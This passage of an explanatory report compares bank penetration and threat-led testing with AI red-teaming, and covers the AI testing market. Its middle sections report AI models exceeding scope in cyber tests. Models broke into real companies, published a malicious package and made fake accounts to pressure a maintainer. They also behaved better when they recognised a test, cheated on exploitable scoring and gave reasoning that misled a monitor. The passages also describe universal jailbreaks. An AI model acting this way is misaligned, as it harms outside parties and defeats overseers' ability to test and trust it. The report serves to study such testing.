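A separate team of outside specialists then spends about four weeks on threat intelligence, working out who might attack this particular bank and how. They might suggest a criminal gang that gets in through a supplier, or an employee who takes a bribe. The bank chooses at least three scenarios, and the authority must approve the intelligence report and the testers' plan before the attack begins.

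The attack lasts at least 12 weeks. The testers report every week to the control team and the authority's test managers. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that the bank still learns what an intruder could do from there. If the blue team notices the testers, the control team has to stop the alarm from spreading, preferably without revealing the test. The test runs on live systems, so a mistake could crash them or lose data. The head of the control team can suspend the test if it becomes too dangerous.

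Afterward, the control team tells the blue team about the test. The testers have four weeks to write their report, and the blue team writes one about what it saw. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the two groups replay it together and work through some of what the testers had no time to try. An ordinary test report might identify a weakness in the bank's network, but the replay can also show the defenders which warning they ignored.

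Once the authority has accepted both reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a plan for repairs. For every finding, the plan must give the cause, the proposed repair, the people responsible and the risk of doing nothing.

Finally, the authority attests that the test followed the rules. This attestation does not certify that the bank is secure, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) states that the test has no pass or fail result.

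If the bank takes all the time it is allowed and the attack lasts 12 weeks, these stages take about 14 months, excluding waits for approval. An anonymous online guide, doratlpt.pages.dev, estimates 12 to 18 months. The bank must repeat the test at least every three years.

There is no official price. Three testers working full time for 12 weeks would cost £324,000 at the £1,800 a day that one British supplier charges for red-teaming. That is more than twenty times the price of Larkfield's twelve-day test, and it excludes the threat intelligence and the bank's own staff time. This is only a rough guess, because the testers may not all work full time and a bank can probably negotiate.

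### What the testers found

The UK regulators used to share CBEST results only with the firms that took part. They published a summary for the first time in 2023, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023). The latest summary, the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic*, came out in January 2026 and reports 469 successful tactics across 13 tests, or about 36 per test.

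Many of the weaknesses were basic. Firms left updates uninstalled, used weak passwords or gave employees more access than they needed. Some employees kept passwords in spreadsheets, and some helpdesks barely checked who was calling them. Firms with badly adjusted alarms were slower to notice the testers.

An ordinary penetration test would find many of these flaws, such as weak passwords, and the price of one £324,000 threat-led test would buy 22 tests like Larkfield's. But an ordinary test with a narrow scope may not include the helpdesk, and it doesn't usually show whether the defenders would notice an intruder. The testers might also rate an exposed password as a minor flaw, when a threat-led test would show that an intruder could use it to reach the payment system.

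American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* took the results as a sign that such gaps persist even at the most regulated institutions. But the regulators test different firms each year, so the results don't show that the tests fail to make banks safer. To find out whether the tests help, the regulators could report how many weaknesses remain when they test the same bank again, but the summary doesn't include this figure.

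The ECB has better evidence on how banks respond to a supervisor's attention, though it comes from a stress test that did not involve breaking into any systems. Banks' average spending on cybersecurity rose by roughly 45% after the exercise, according to a summary of the ECB's study by the consultancy iason. The effect was larger at banks that had lagged behind, and the strongest responses came from banks that received detailed findings and inspections. Cyprus Mail's *ECB cyber test sparks major shift in bank defences* (2026) reports that the number of unsupported critical systems fell by 41%. The ECB was judging its own exercise, and higher spending does not always improve security, but replacing old systems almost certainly helps.

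### Why the tests stayed deep

The two remedies leave the buyer with very different amounts of control.

| | CREST-accredited test | CHECK test | Threat-led test under EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tester | The client | The customer, from firms the NCSC has approved | The bank, unless the authority objects |
| Who sets the scope | The client | The customer and the testing firm | The bank, with the authority's approval |
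| Who sees the report | The client, and anyone it chooses to show | The customer and usually the NCSC | The bank, the testers and the authority |
| What follows poor testing | CREST may discipline the firm if somebody complains | The NCSC may spot it in a sample | The authority can step in during the test or withhold the attestation |
| What follows serious findings | The client decides | The customer decides | The bank must send the authority a plan for repairs |

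CHECK is the most useful comparison, because an expert agency reads those reports as well. But the NCSC reads only a sample, and does so after the work is over, when it is too late to add a week or widen the scope. A bank's test authority approves the plan before the attack starts, and the law sets a minimum of 12 weeks. To keep a test deep, a supervisor therefore probably needs some control over the design as well as access to the result.

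The authority has good reasons to use that control. Like the Air Force when it attacked Multics, it gains little from a gentle test. It doesn't pay for the testers' time, and it has to worry about the damage to other banks if the tested one fails.

The lack of a pass mark also helps. Unlike the British public bodies, a bank can report an embarrassing break-in and still get its attestation if it ran the test properly and planned the repairs.

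Banks still have reason to hide weaknesses, though. Tuominen, a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, says in *Upgrading banks' capacity to deal with digital risks* (2026) that the results will inform supervisors' overall view of a bank's defenses. The EU rules encourage authorities to have different people manage a test and supervise the bank while the test is under way, but the supervisors still receive the summary and the repair plan. A bank that expects trouble from its supervisor therefore has some reason to argue for easier scenarios, and the test managers need enough skill to notice when it does.

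### How few firms get one

By March 2026 the ECB had notified more than 80 banking groups for testing in the first three-year cycle, or about 27 tests a year if it spreads them evenly. National authorities will add other firms, such as stock exchanges and the largest insurers and payment companies. The card standard, by comparison, applies to every company that accepts cards. The European Commission restricted the tests because they are complex and risky. Testing only a few big banks also makes sense when the failure of one could spread to the rest.

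Even this small program may run short of testers. During the consultation on the EU rules, firms complained that the requirements for testers were too strict for the number available, according to *Comparing the TIBER-EU Framework with Other Established Non-EU TLPT Frameworks* (2026) by MFSA, Malta's financial regulator. The paper also cites a May 2026 Bank of Italy study that found a shortage of skilled people and a concentrated market. MFSA suggests counting experience from similar tests outside the EU, especially in the UK and Canada. In exceptional cases, the EU rules let a bank hire testers who don't meet every requirement if it takes steps to manage the extra risk.

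Threat-led tests still rely partly on accreditation. CBEST testers must come from CREST-accredited firms, and testers under the EU rules must show suitable certificates. If the exams are weak, the authority has to judge testers by their references and work.

The UK regulators introduced a companion framework, STAR-FS, in 2024 to bring threat-led testing to more financial firms. STAR-FS would still not cover Larkfield. Testers who attack Larkfield's bank might expose a weakness in the payment system, but they would have no reason to look at Larkfield's prescription database.

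## What changes when the system under test is an AI model

After Larkfield's developers repair the faulty order page, the tester repeats the attack and sees that it no longer works. One retest is usually enough, because software normally responds to the same request in the same way. Testers treat software flaws that appear only intermittently, such as those that depend on timing, as awkward exceptions, but in an AI model intermittent flaws are normal.

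### A failure rate instead of a flaw

Suppose testers ask Larkfield's assistant 300 questions about medicines and it never recommends a dangerous dose. If it gave a dangerous answer 1% of the time, the chance of 300 safe answers in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. For any number of independent trials n without a failure, the upper bound p comes from

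(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 300 questions can't show that. If customers ask the assistant 1,000 such questions a day, the result is still compatible with ten dangerous answers a day, or 10,000 for a frontier developer whose model handles a million such questions a day.

The table shows what a tighter bound would cost if a person needed one minute per question and charged £1,600 a day, the British supplier's rate for AI penetration testing.

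| Questions without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures a day in a million uses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | £1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | £10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | £100,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | £1,000,000 |

Testers can use software to ask the questions much more cheaply, and a second model to grade the answers. But if the second model misses half of the dangerous answers, a test of 300 questions that flags none only rules out failure rates above 2%.

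Repairs have the same problem. Suppose the testers find six dangerous answers in 300, the developer retrains the model, and another 300 questions produce none. The retraining probably helped, but a model that still failed once in a thousand questions would pass that retest about three times in four. The retraining may also have changed the model's answers to questions that nobody asked again.

Some weaknesses in AI models have been hard to fix. Sinha and colleagues point out that researchers have known for over a decade how to fool image classifiers with slightly altered pictures, and have made little progress in preventing it. Computer security has a few problems like this too, such as Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors. The security industry handles these by blocking the specific attacks it knows about and adding other layers of defense.

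AI developers do much the same with filters around the model, but filters also block legitimate users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that Fable's filters will block some harmless requests because the company chose a wide safety margin. Repairing the order page has no downside for Larkfield's customers, but a stricter filter on the assistant might block a nurse's question about the maximum dose of a painkiller.

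A test report on an AI model goes out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting models and the software around them. They want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A hospital that accepts a yearly penetration test from Larkfield should be much warier of a yearly test of its assistant.

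### Attackers choose their questions

The 1% bound holds only for questions like the ones the testers asked, and only if the trials are independent. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes testers with limited time who kept returning to the same area of risk because they could easily get harmful answers there. Suppose Larkfield's 300 questions are 20 ideas, each worded 15 ways, and the assistant responds the same way to every wording of an idea. The testers then have only 20 independent trials, and the upper bound rises to 14%.

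Testing a model on even a varied set of questions reveals little about how it will respond to somebody who is trying to make it fail. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can do better, because they learn from each refusal and change their approach. Once an attack works, they can reuse it and share it with others.

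The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has measured how long its testers take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The UK government said, when announcing AISI's first report on trends in frontier AI, that this time had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models. But the testers still found some way to bypass the safeguards of every system they tested. Several hours of skilled work costs less than one day's fee at the British supplier's rate, and the attacker can then use the jailbreak for any number of requests.

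A buyer worried about attackers might learn more from how long a skilled team took to get past the model's safeguards than from the share of questions the model answered safely. But that time depends on who is on the team, as Anderson complained about tiger teams in 1972.

### What counts as one flaw?

The security industry gives each publicly known vulnerability a number in a shared catalog, CVE, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. Another catalog, CWE, lists general types of weakness. AI testing has no agreed equivalent for the ways a model can misbehave. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating each unpatchable weakness as a type, like a CWE entry, and each specific way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability, like a CVE entry.

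Shared records could prevent some repeated mistakes. Researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its models. OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have avoided this.

Deciding whether two reports describe the same flaw would still be difficult. Suppose two hunters submit jailbreaks that use different words but seem to rely on the same trick. If these were software flaws, engineers could look for the faulty code and see whether one repair stopped both. A model has no faulty line of code to find, and retraining might stop one jailbreak while only making the other less reliable. If the company counts them as duplicates, it pays one hunter and annoys the other. If it counts them as separate, it may have to pay for the same weakness dozens of times.

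Severity is also hard to agree on. Anthropic's system card reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, but a customer can't compare that with another developer's claim unless both use the same scale. The scale would also have to consider what the attacker gains. Sinha and colleagues cite criticism that jailbreak research ignores whether people could find the same material with a web search.

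Sometimes whether an AI system's behavior is a flaw depends only on what its owner wants. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe a 2024 exercise with the US standards agency NIST that enrolled 457 members of the public. Participants tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice about food, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers. Giving away an ending is a flaw in that guide, but not in a general chatbot asked to summarize a plot.

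A dangerous-capability evaluation may assess what a model can do without finding a flaw. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It released the model to the public as Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as the previous version, and offered it only to vetted users as Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards.

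Paying a bounty for a capability estimate like this makes no sense, because a low estimate can be as informative as a high one. Paying evaluators for their time makes more sense, but it has the familiar problem that an evaluator who gives up early will underestimate the model's capabilities. A developer who wants to release the model has little reason to complain about that.

### When the model recognizes the test

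A model that recognizes a test can distort the result, much as a bank's defenders would if they knew about a threat-led test. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

Anthropic's latest figures come from automated audits of its models' behavior. In 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2 transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked its awareness of being tested to a choice it made (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). The share was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

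This count sensibly leaves out transcripts in which nothing linked the awareness to the model's behavior. But customers need the 43% less than they need an estimate of how much, and in which direction, the awareness changed that behavior, and cheema complains that the company gives little or no such estimate.

A model may behave very differently when it is told that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which models were given a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time, but 7% of the time when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

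peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single artificial task. But if they hold more widely, a test that Fable 5.2 recognized could understate its misbehavior almost fivefold. Fable 5.2 also took very few shortcuts in most of the other tasks peralice had designed as traps, yet it cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable weaknesses.

A larger sample doesn't solve this problem, because even three hundred thousand trials of an obvious test only give a precise estimate of how the model behaves when the test is obvious. Testers can make the test more realistic, but realistic data and software take work to build. A cheaper test is presumably easier for the model to recognize, so it may also give a more flattering result. This is a concern in a market where many buyers only want a report and may choose the cheaper test.

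### The tests that reached real companies

A model that treats its surroundings as a test can also behave worse. In 2026, several organizations found that models in cybersecurity tests had taken actions nobody intended, some against real companies. In these tests, the model acts as a penetration tester. Evaluators give it a fictional scenario and ask it to retrieve a secret from a target machine, usually with the model's normal safeguards against hacking switched off.

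Anthropic found four such incidents, all in exercises built by the same outside partner. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An internal research model broke into outsiders' systems but stopped once it recognized they were real.

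AISI also had an incident in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately given models internet access, whereas the access in Anthropic's tests was accidental. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond what AISI had intended. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm.

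A human penetration tester works under rules of engagement that define which systems are in scope and what to do if something goes wrong. None of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents defined the scope, and the models then worked for 10 to 34 hours per run without a person stepping in. A human tester who unexpectedly reached an unfamiliar company's network would be expected to stop and call the client, and might be prosecuted for carrying on.

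Clearer rules would have helped with some models. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But stronger hints that its surroundings were real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A penetration-testing firm would soon lose its clients if its staff ignored the scope in even 30% of such jobs.

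The models' own explanations turned out to be poor evidence. In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It later regretted making such strong claims, having found that the models' reasoning was biased toward that conclusion. Mythos 5's reasoning would even have persuaded one of Anthropic's automated monitors that nothing real was at stake. Based on pre-release tests, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

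In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's study of its own incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when a model writes that everything around it is simulated. That seems right, since otherwise a model's claim that it was in a simulation could excuse almost any test result.

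Good behavior is harder to interpret. Anthropic thinks changes in training reduced the biased reasoning and gives some evidence for this, but it is cautious about how far simulation results apply to the real world. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they recognized the test. A buyer who sees only the score can't tell which explanation is right either.

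The incidents have made this kind of testing more cumbersome. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its work around the end of September, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. It restricted internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. Live monitoring covers part of what the control team does in a bank's threat-led test. Restricting internet access makes the tests less realistic, because AISI had provided it to give models the tools a real attacker would have.

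Anthropic now sets requirements for outside partners that run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Such precautions will probably make it harder for small testing firms to enter the business, but they are still worth having, because Anthropic missed one of the four incidents in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. The company then searched a broader set of about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

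### Does the security analogy still work?

Critics questioned the term "red-teaming" well before these incidents. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, along with the research literature. The exercises differed in purpose, testers and the decisions that followed, and only half led to published examples of harmful behavior. A US presidential order had nevertheless made red-teaming central to its plans for AI safety, but its definition left most of these matters open. Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk verged on "security theater".

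Sinha and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI red-teaming should become a specialized branch of security red-teaming. Three of them, including Sinha and Feffer, had also worked on the 2024 paper, so this is less of a reversal than it sounds. They agree that AI red teams often lack clear rules and realistic attackers, and think the teams should adopt both from security, as they did the name.

Their case is convincing for a product like Larkfield's assistant. An attacker who wants the prescriptions will go through the model or the database behind it, whichever is easier. If one team tests the model and another tests the database, both could miss an attack that combines a small weakness in each.

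Sinha and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that AI systems are fundamentally different from other software and need their own bounty programs and centers for handling reports. On this view, security's methods could impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Kennedy and colleagues, also writing in 2025, accept that AI red-teaming draws on security techniques but find that it "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation". They describe its main aim as coverage, a full view of the harm a system might do. A penetration tester with twelve days at Larkfield has a narrower aim, and can write a useful report after finding one route to the prescriptions.

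Penetration testing is a weaker precedent for measuring how often a model fails, and weakest for measuring what it can do. Penetration testers have little experience estimating rates, and an AI model might recognize that it is being tested, which the systems they usually attack cannot do.

Sinha and colleagues wrote in 2025 that misaligned models appeared to pose very little risk, or misbehaved only in artificial scenarios. In the exercises of 2026, which were also artificial, models broke into real companies. A better comparison for this problem, which the 2025 paper also mentions, is the insider threat, where an employee misuses the access their employer has given them. Security firms have always had to worry about this with their own testers, who learn how to break into the firms' clients.

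## Who sells AI red-teaming and who buys it

Irregular, a startup that tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, was the outside partner in Anthropic's four incidents. It also ran tests for OpenAI, Meta and Google, and the same problem in its test environment led models from all four developers to break into real systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told the developers in late July and that they then told the public separately, with Google last. Four large developers could share one small supplier because this market has few sellers and buyers.

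Many more companies, like Larkfield, put somebody else's model into a product and want to know how it might go wrong. They mostly buy software that runs the attacks for them. Several sellers serve both kinds of customer, but the two purchases are quite different.

### What frontier developers buy

Amazon hired a firm called Alice to attack Nova Premier, then Amazon's most capable model, before its release. According to Alice's *Validate Model Safety and Benchmark Against Competitors for Responsible Deployment* (2026), specialists wrote the prompts by hand and worked blind, so that Amazon's assumptions would not influence them. They covered the eight kinds of risk Amazon tracks, including privacy and fairness. They also tested competing models and told Amazon how its own compared.

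Amazon used the findings in its safety decisions before the launch. The public learned only that Nova Premier had come out safer than its competitors. Alice doesn't name the competitors or give any failure rates, so the claim is of little use to a customer choosing between models. Amazon also probably wouldn't have agreed to appear in a case study in which its model came last. For both reasons, the published comparison is weak evidence of the test's quality, even if the test was excellent.

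Alice began in 2018, under the name ActiveFence, by tracking fraudsters and extremists for large online platforms. It now uses its records of their behavior to design attacks on models. Alice (2026) announced $140 million of new funding in August, and said it worked with eight of the ten leading AI developers and had nearly $100 million in annual recurring revenue. Some of that revenue presumably comes from the older business, since Alice still protects users of TikTok and other platforms. *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship* (Dina, 2026) gives estimates of the firm's value ranging from $700 million to nearly $1 billion. Alice's chief executive, citing confidentiality, would not tell Bloomberg which models the firm had tested.

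A developer can also buy materials for a repair. Alice's *Foundation Models, Fortified for Endurance* offers examples for training models and filters, and imitation company systems for testing AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). Alice promises delivery in days or weeks. It gives no prices and invites buyers to ask for a demonstration. The closest public price is still the £1,600 a day that the British supplier charges for AI penetration testing, probably with customers like Larkfield in mind.

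More of Gray Swan's work reaches the public. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University founded the company, which raised $40 million in May 2026. The funding announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), counts 11 recent system cards that cite the company's tests. A system card is the safety document that a developer writes and publishes with a new model, and the developer decides how much of the tester's work to include.

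Irregular is more specialized. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind hired it to find out how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud, and to recommend ways to prevent it. When Irregular (2025) announced that it had raised $80 million, it said only that its annual revenue was in the "millions". Haize Labs is smaller still. It raised a $12.5 million seed round, according to the funding tracker SignalBase. A PamPam listing that Haize Labs appears to have written itself names OpenAI and Anthropic as customers, alongside banks and insurers.

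METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, relies largely on donations. It keeps a public catalog of incidents in which AI agents went beyond the limits people had set and sometimes tried to hide it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alice raises $140M as its AI security business grows more than 500%* (2026). Irregular was much less forthcoming about its own incidents. When Martin asked in early August whether the problem had affected other clients, a spokesperson declined to go into details (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, 2026). Google's disclosure came the following month.

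Confidentiality is normal for a company that works under contract, and a penetration tester would not name Larkfield to a journalist either. But these models broke into the systems of companies that had signed no contract. A nonprofit can more easily put outsiders' interests first, though METR also depends on developers for access to unreleased models and has to negotiate the terms of that access.

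### What everyone else buys

Suppose Larkfield wants to test its medicines assistant before launch and chooses Alice's product for ordinary companies. Larkfield writes down its rules, such as never recommending more than the maximum dose, and software runs thousands of attacks based on them. Alice's *WonderBuild* promises a list of flaws ranked by severity, advice on fixing each one, and documents that match the findings to the regulations the customer must follow.

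These documents are advertised to Larkfield's security, legal and compliance staff. Alice tells customers that the product will "give your launch committee a green light", which is odd to promise before anyone has run a test. Alice also promises that it will find what attackers could exploit. A good test can do both, but a manager who wants to launch soon will probably care more about getting approval.

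Outsiders such as regulators and AI insurers may also want to see the results, and Gray Swan offers to prepare companies for their requirements. An insurer will find a red-teaming report as hard to judge as the hospital found Larkfield's penetration test.

HiddenLayer sells mainly to large organizations. In September, HiddenLayer (2026) announced $100 million of funding and more than 50 new customers over the past year, including banks, airlines and US defense agencies. It offers simulated attacks as part of a package that also monitors AI systems in use, and it plans to spend the funding mainly on monitoring.

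Larkfield could also run its own tests of the assistant with Promptfoo, a free program that sends attacks to an AI application and grades the responses. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, reported in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used it, 130,000 of them in a typical month, and that teams at over a quarter of the 500 largest US companies relied on it. The company that makes Promptfoo had 23 employees, a fifth as many as the consultancy @stake had when Symantec bought it.

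If Larkfield would rather hire people, it can go to security companies. Some consultancies now test AI systems for a day rate, and a few of them have CREST's new accreditation. HackerOne and other bounty platforms also sell AI red-teaming. These suppliers may know less about models than Alice or Gray Swan, but they have long experience with the databases and websites connected to models, where many of Larkfield's prescriptions could leak.

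| | Frontier developer | Company that uses somebody else's model |
|---|---|---|
| Typical purchase | Expert testing of a model before release | Automated testing of a product, sometimes with consultants |
| What the buyer receives | Attacks that worked, estimates of what the model can do, comparisons with competitors | A ranked list of flaws, advice on repairs, documents for whoever approves the launch |
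| Price | Private contract | Nothing for open-source tools, a quote for commercial software, or about £1,600 a day for a consultant |
| Who sees the result | The developer, and the public if the developer or seller publishes some of it | Security, legal and compliance staff, and perhaps a customer, insurer or regulator |

Nobody has a reliable figure for the size of this market. New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market* counts $817 million raised in 33 deals between early 2025 and early 2026, more than half of it by five companies. That total includes companies that sell filters and governance software. New Market Pitch also sells market reports, so it gains from making the market look important.

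The sellers' growth figures are not much more helpful. HiddenLayer's recurring revenue grew more than tenfold in a year, and Alice's AI business grew more than 500% in two years. Neither company gives a starting figure, and tenfold growth could mean, for example, going from $200,000 to $2 million. Customer counts are more informative where sellers give them. Gray Swan had just over 20 paying customers.

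### Who is buying the testers

Larger security companies have bought several AI testing startups since 2024. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence that year, and in 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI and Check Point bought Lakera. F5, which sells equipment and software for delivering and protecting applications, agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI, whose software both attacks AI systems and protects them. According to Paladin Capital Group's *Paladin led the Series A and follow-on financings for CalypsoAI*, investors had put just over $40 million into the startup, so most of them probably made a profit on the sale.

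Companies that supply tools to programmers have also made acquisitions in this market. Red Hat, known for its version of the Linux operating system, bought Chatterbox Labs. Anaconda, which distributes software for the Python programming language, bought Enkrypt AI in August 2026 to add security and compliance features to its platform, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026).

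An AI developer's purchase of a testing company is more awkward, because the developer's own models are among the things that need testing. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy Promptfoo and build its tests into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that run AI agents. In June, OpenAI began closing its own evaluation product and directing users to Promptfoo, according to its guide to the move.

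Two other developers made security deals in October, but neither deal was for a firm that red-teams models for clients. *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Coker, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to buy Opaque Systems, whose technology protects sensitive data while AI programs are using it. Cohere agreed to buy AISLE, which finds and repairs unknown flaws in ordinary software. *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (Nichols, 2026) reports that by mid-November Cohere had completed that purchase and also bought a code review startup.

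Penetration testing companies are consolidating too. NetSPI and Synack, two large sellers of these tests, agreed to merge in a deal backed by the private equity firm KKR. Disrupts' *NetSPI and Synack merge to build $200m+ offensive security platform* describes a plan to build AI agents into the combined service, whose customers already include US federal agencies.

Larkfield may benefit from this in the short run, because it can add AI testing to an existing contract. But it will be able to choose from fewer firms that sell only testing. @stake promoted that kind of independence as a selling point in 2000.

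### Testers that also sell protection

Suppose Alice's testers get Larkfield's assistant to reveal another customer's prescription. Larkfield could stop the assistant from looking up anyone but the logged-in customer, which might take a developer two days. Or it could buy a filter that checks every answer and blocks any containing private information, for, say, £30,000 a year. The first repair is cheaper and more reliable, but a company that sells filters has a reason to recommend the filter.

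Most sellers in this market face this temptation. Alice feeds its test findings directly into WonderFence, its own filter. Gray Swan sells Shade, which attacks AI systems automatically, and Cygnal, which blocks dangerous behavior. *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026) describes two more startups, Pillar and Straiker, that sell attacks and protection together. Promptfoo can turn the flaws it finds into rules for blocking similar attacks, according to the research company Sacra.

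The seller gains by finding many alarming flaws before Larkfield buys the filter, but few afterward, because each new flaw is then also a failure of its own product. The card standard forbids a firewall administrator from testing the firewall, but Larkfield's assistant handles no card numbers, so that rule would not stop the seller from testing its own filter.

Alice describes the danger in a way that suits a company selling protection. Its funding announcement cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as finding that attackers can still break well-defended models at a high rate. SiliconANGLE's article on the funding cites the same report but adds that harmful outputs have become harder to obtain. Both statements can be true, and a buyer deciding how much to spend on a filter needs to know both.

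Selling red-teaming and filters together has an advantage, because people who regularly attack models know what a filter has to stop. Gray Swan runs a competition in which more than 15,000 people attack AI models, and it uses the resulting attacks, about a million of them, to train both Shade and Cygnal. One of Alice's investors describes a similar loop, in which real attacks "seed the tests, the tests tune the guardrails".

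But a filter trained on the attacks used to test it will tend to do well on the test. As an invented example, suppose a filter blocks 95% of attacks like those in the seller's collection and 70% of other attacks. It would let through about one attack in 20 in the seller's test, but nearly one in three attacks of other kinds. A careful seller would keep some attacks out of the filter's training to test it fairly. Larkfield can't easily check whether the seller does this, but it can pay a different company to run the test.

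### Testers with only a few clients

Frontier developers have fewer red-teaming firms to choose from, and the firms that want their business have fewer potential customers. If Gray Swan's customers all paid the same, each would account for almost 5% of its revenue, but the developers among them probably pay more than the others. Gray Swan also advertises itself to ordinary companies as the firm that the leading developers trust, so losing one of those developers would hurt its sales to other customers too.

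Security firms can have far more clients. Horizon3.ai, which sells automated penetration tests, has more than 6,500, according to SiliconANGLE's *Horizon3.ai raises $250M at $2B-plus valuation for autonomous pentesting* (2026). If they all paid the same, losing one would cost it about 0.015% of its revenue, so it could give any one of them bad news with little financial risk.

Having thousands of clients does not guarantee honest tests, though. British firms sold shallow tests because many clients wanted something cheap. A tester that depends on a few developers may instead soften or delay a finding to keep one of them happy. The closest precedent is @stake, which earned a large share of its income from Microsoft when it parted with Dan Geer.

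There are also reasons to expect tougher tests from the firms that red-team for frontier developers. A developer that ignores a dangerous flaw may have to explain it to the press and to governments a few weeks after release. Developers have few other firms to turn to if they dismiss a tester, so a respected tester has some bargaining power. They also pay partly for a tester's reputation, so a tester publicly caught going easy on one developer would be worth much less to the others.

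Even an honest tester can make the same mistake for every developer that hires it. If each developer had used a different firm, one faulty environment would have affected the models of one developer instead of four. The developers might also have noticed the problem sooner by comparing results. Using several testers costs more, and each one needs access to an unreleased model, but the 2026 incidents are a good reason to pay for it.

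Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, is also on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. OpenAI is one of the developers that cite Gray Swan in their system cards. Kolter is a leading researcher on attacks against AI models, so both organizations have obvious reasons to want him. But readers of an OpenAI system card should know about the connection when they judge how independent its outside testing was.

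OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo goes further, because it gives a developer control of a tool used to test both its own models and its competitors'. Webster and D'Angelo promised that the program would stay open source and keep working with other companies' models. That helps a good deal, since anyone can copy the program if OpenAI neglects it, and anyone can read the tests, so a hidden bias toward OpenAI's models would be hard to maintain. OpenAI could more easily put off writing a new kind of test that its own models would fail, and outsiders would be less likely to notice.

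### What automation does to the price

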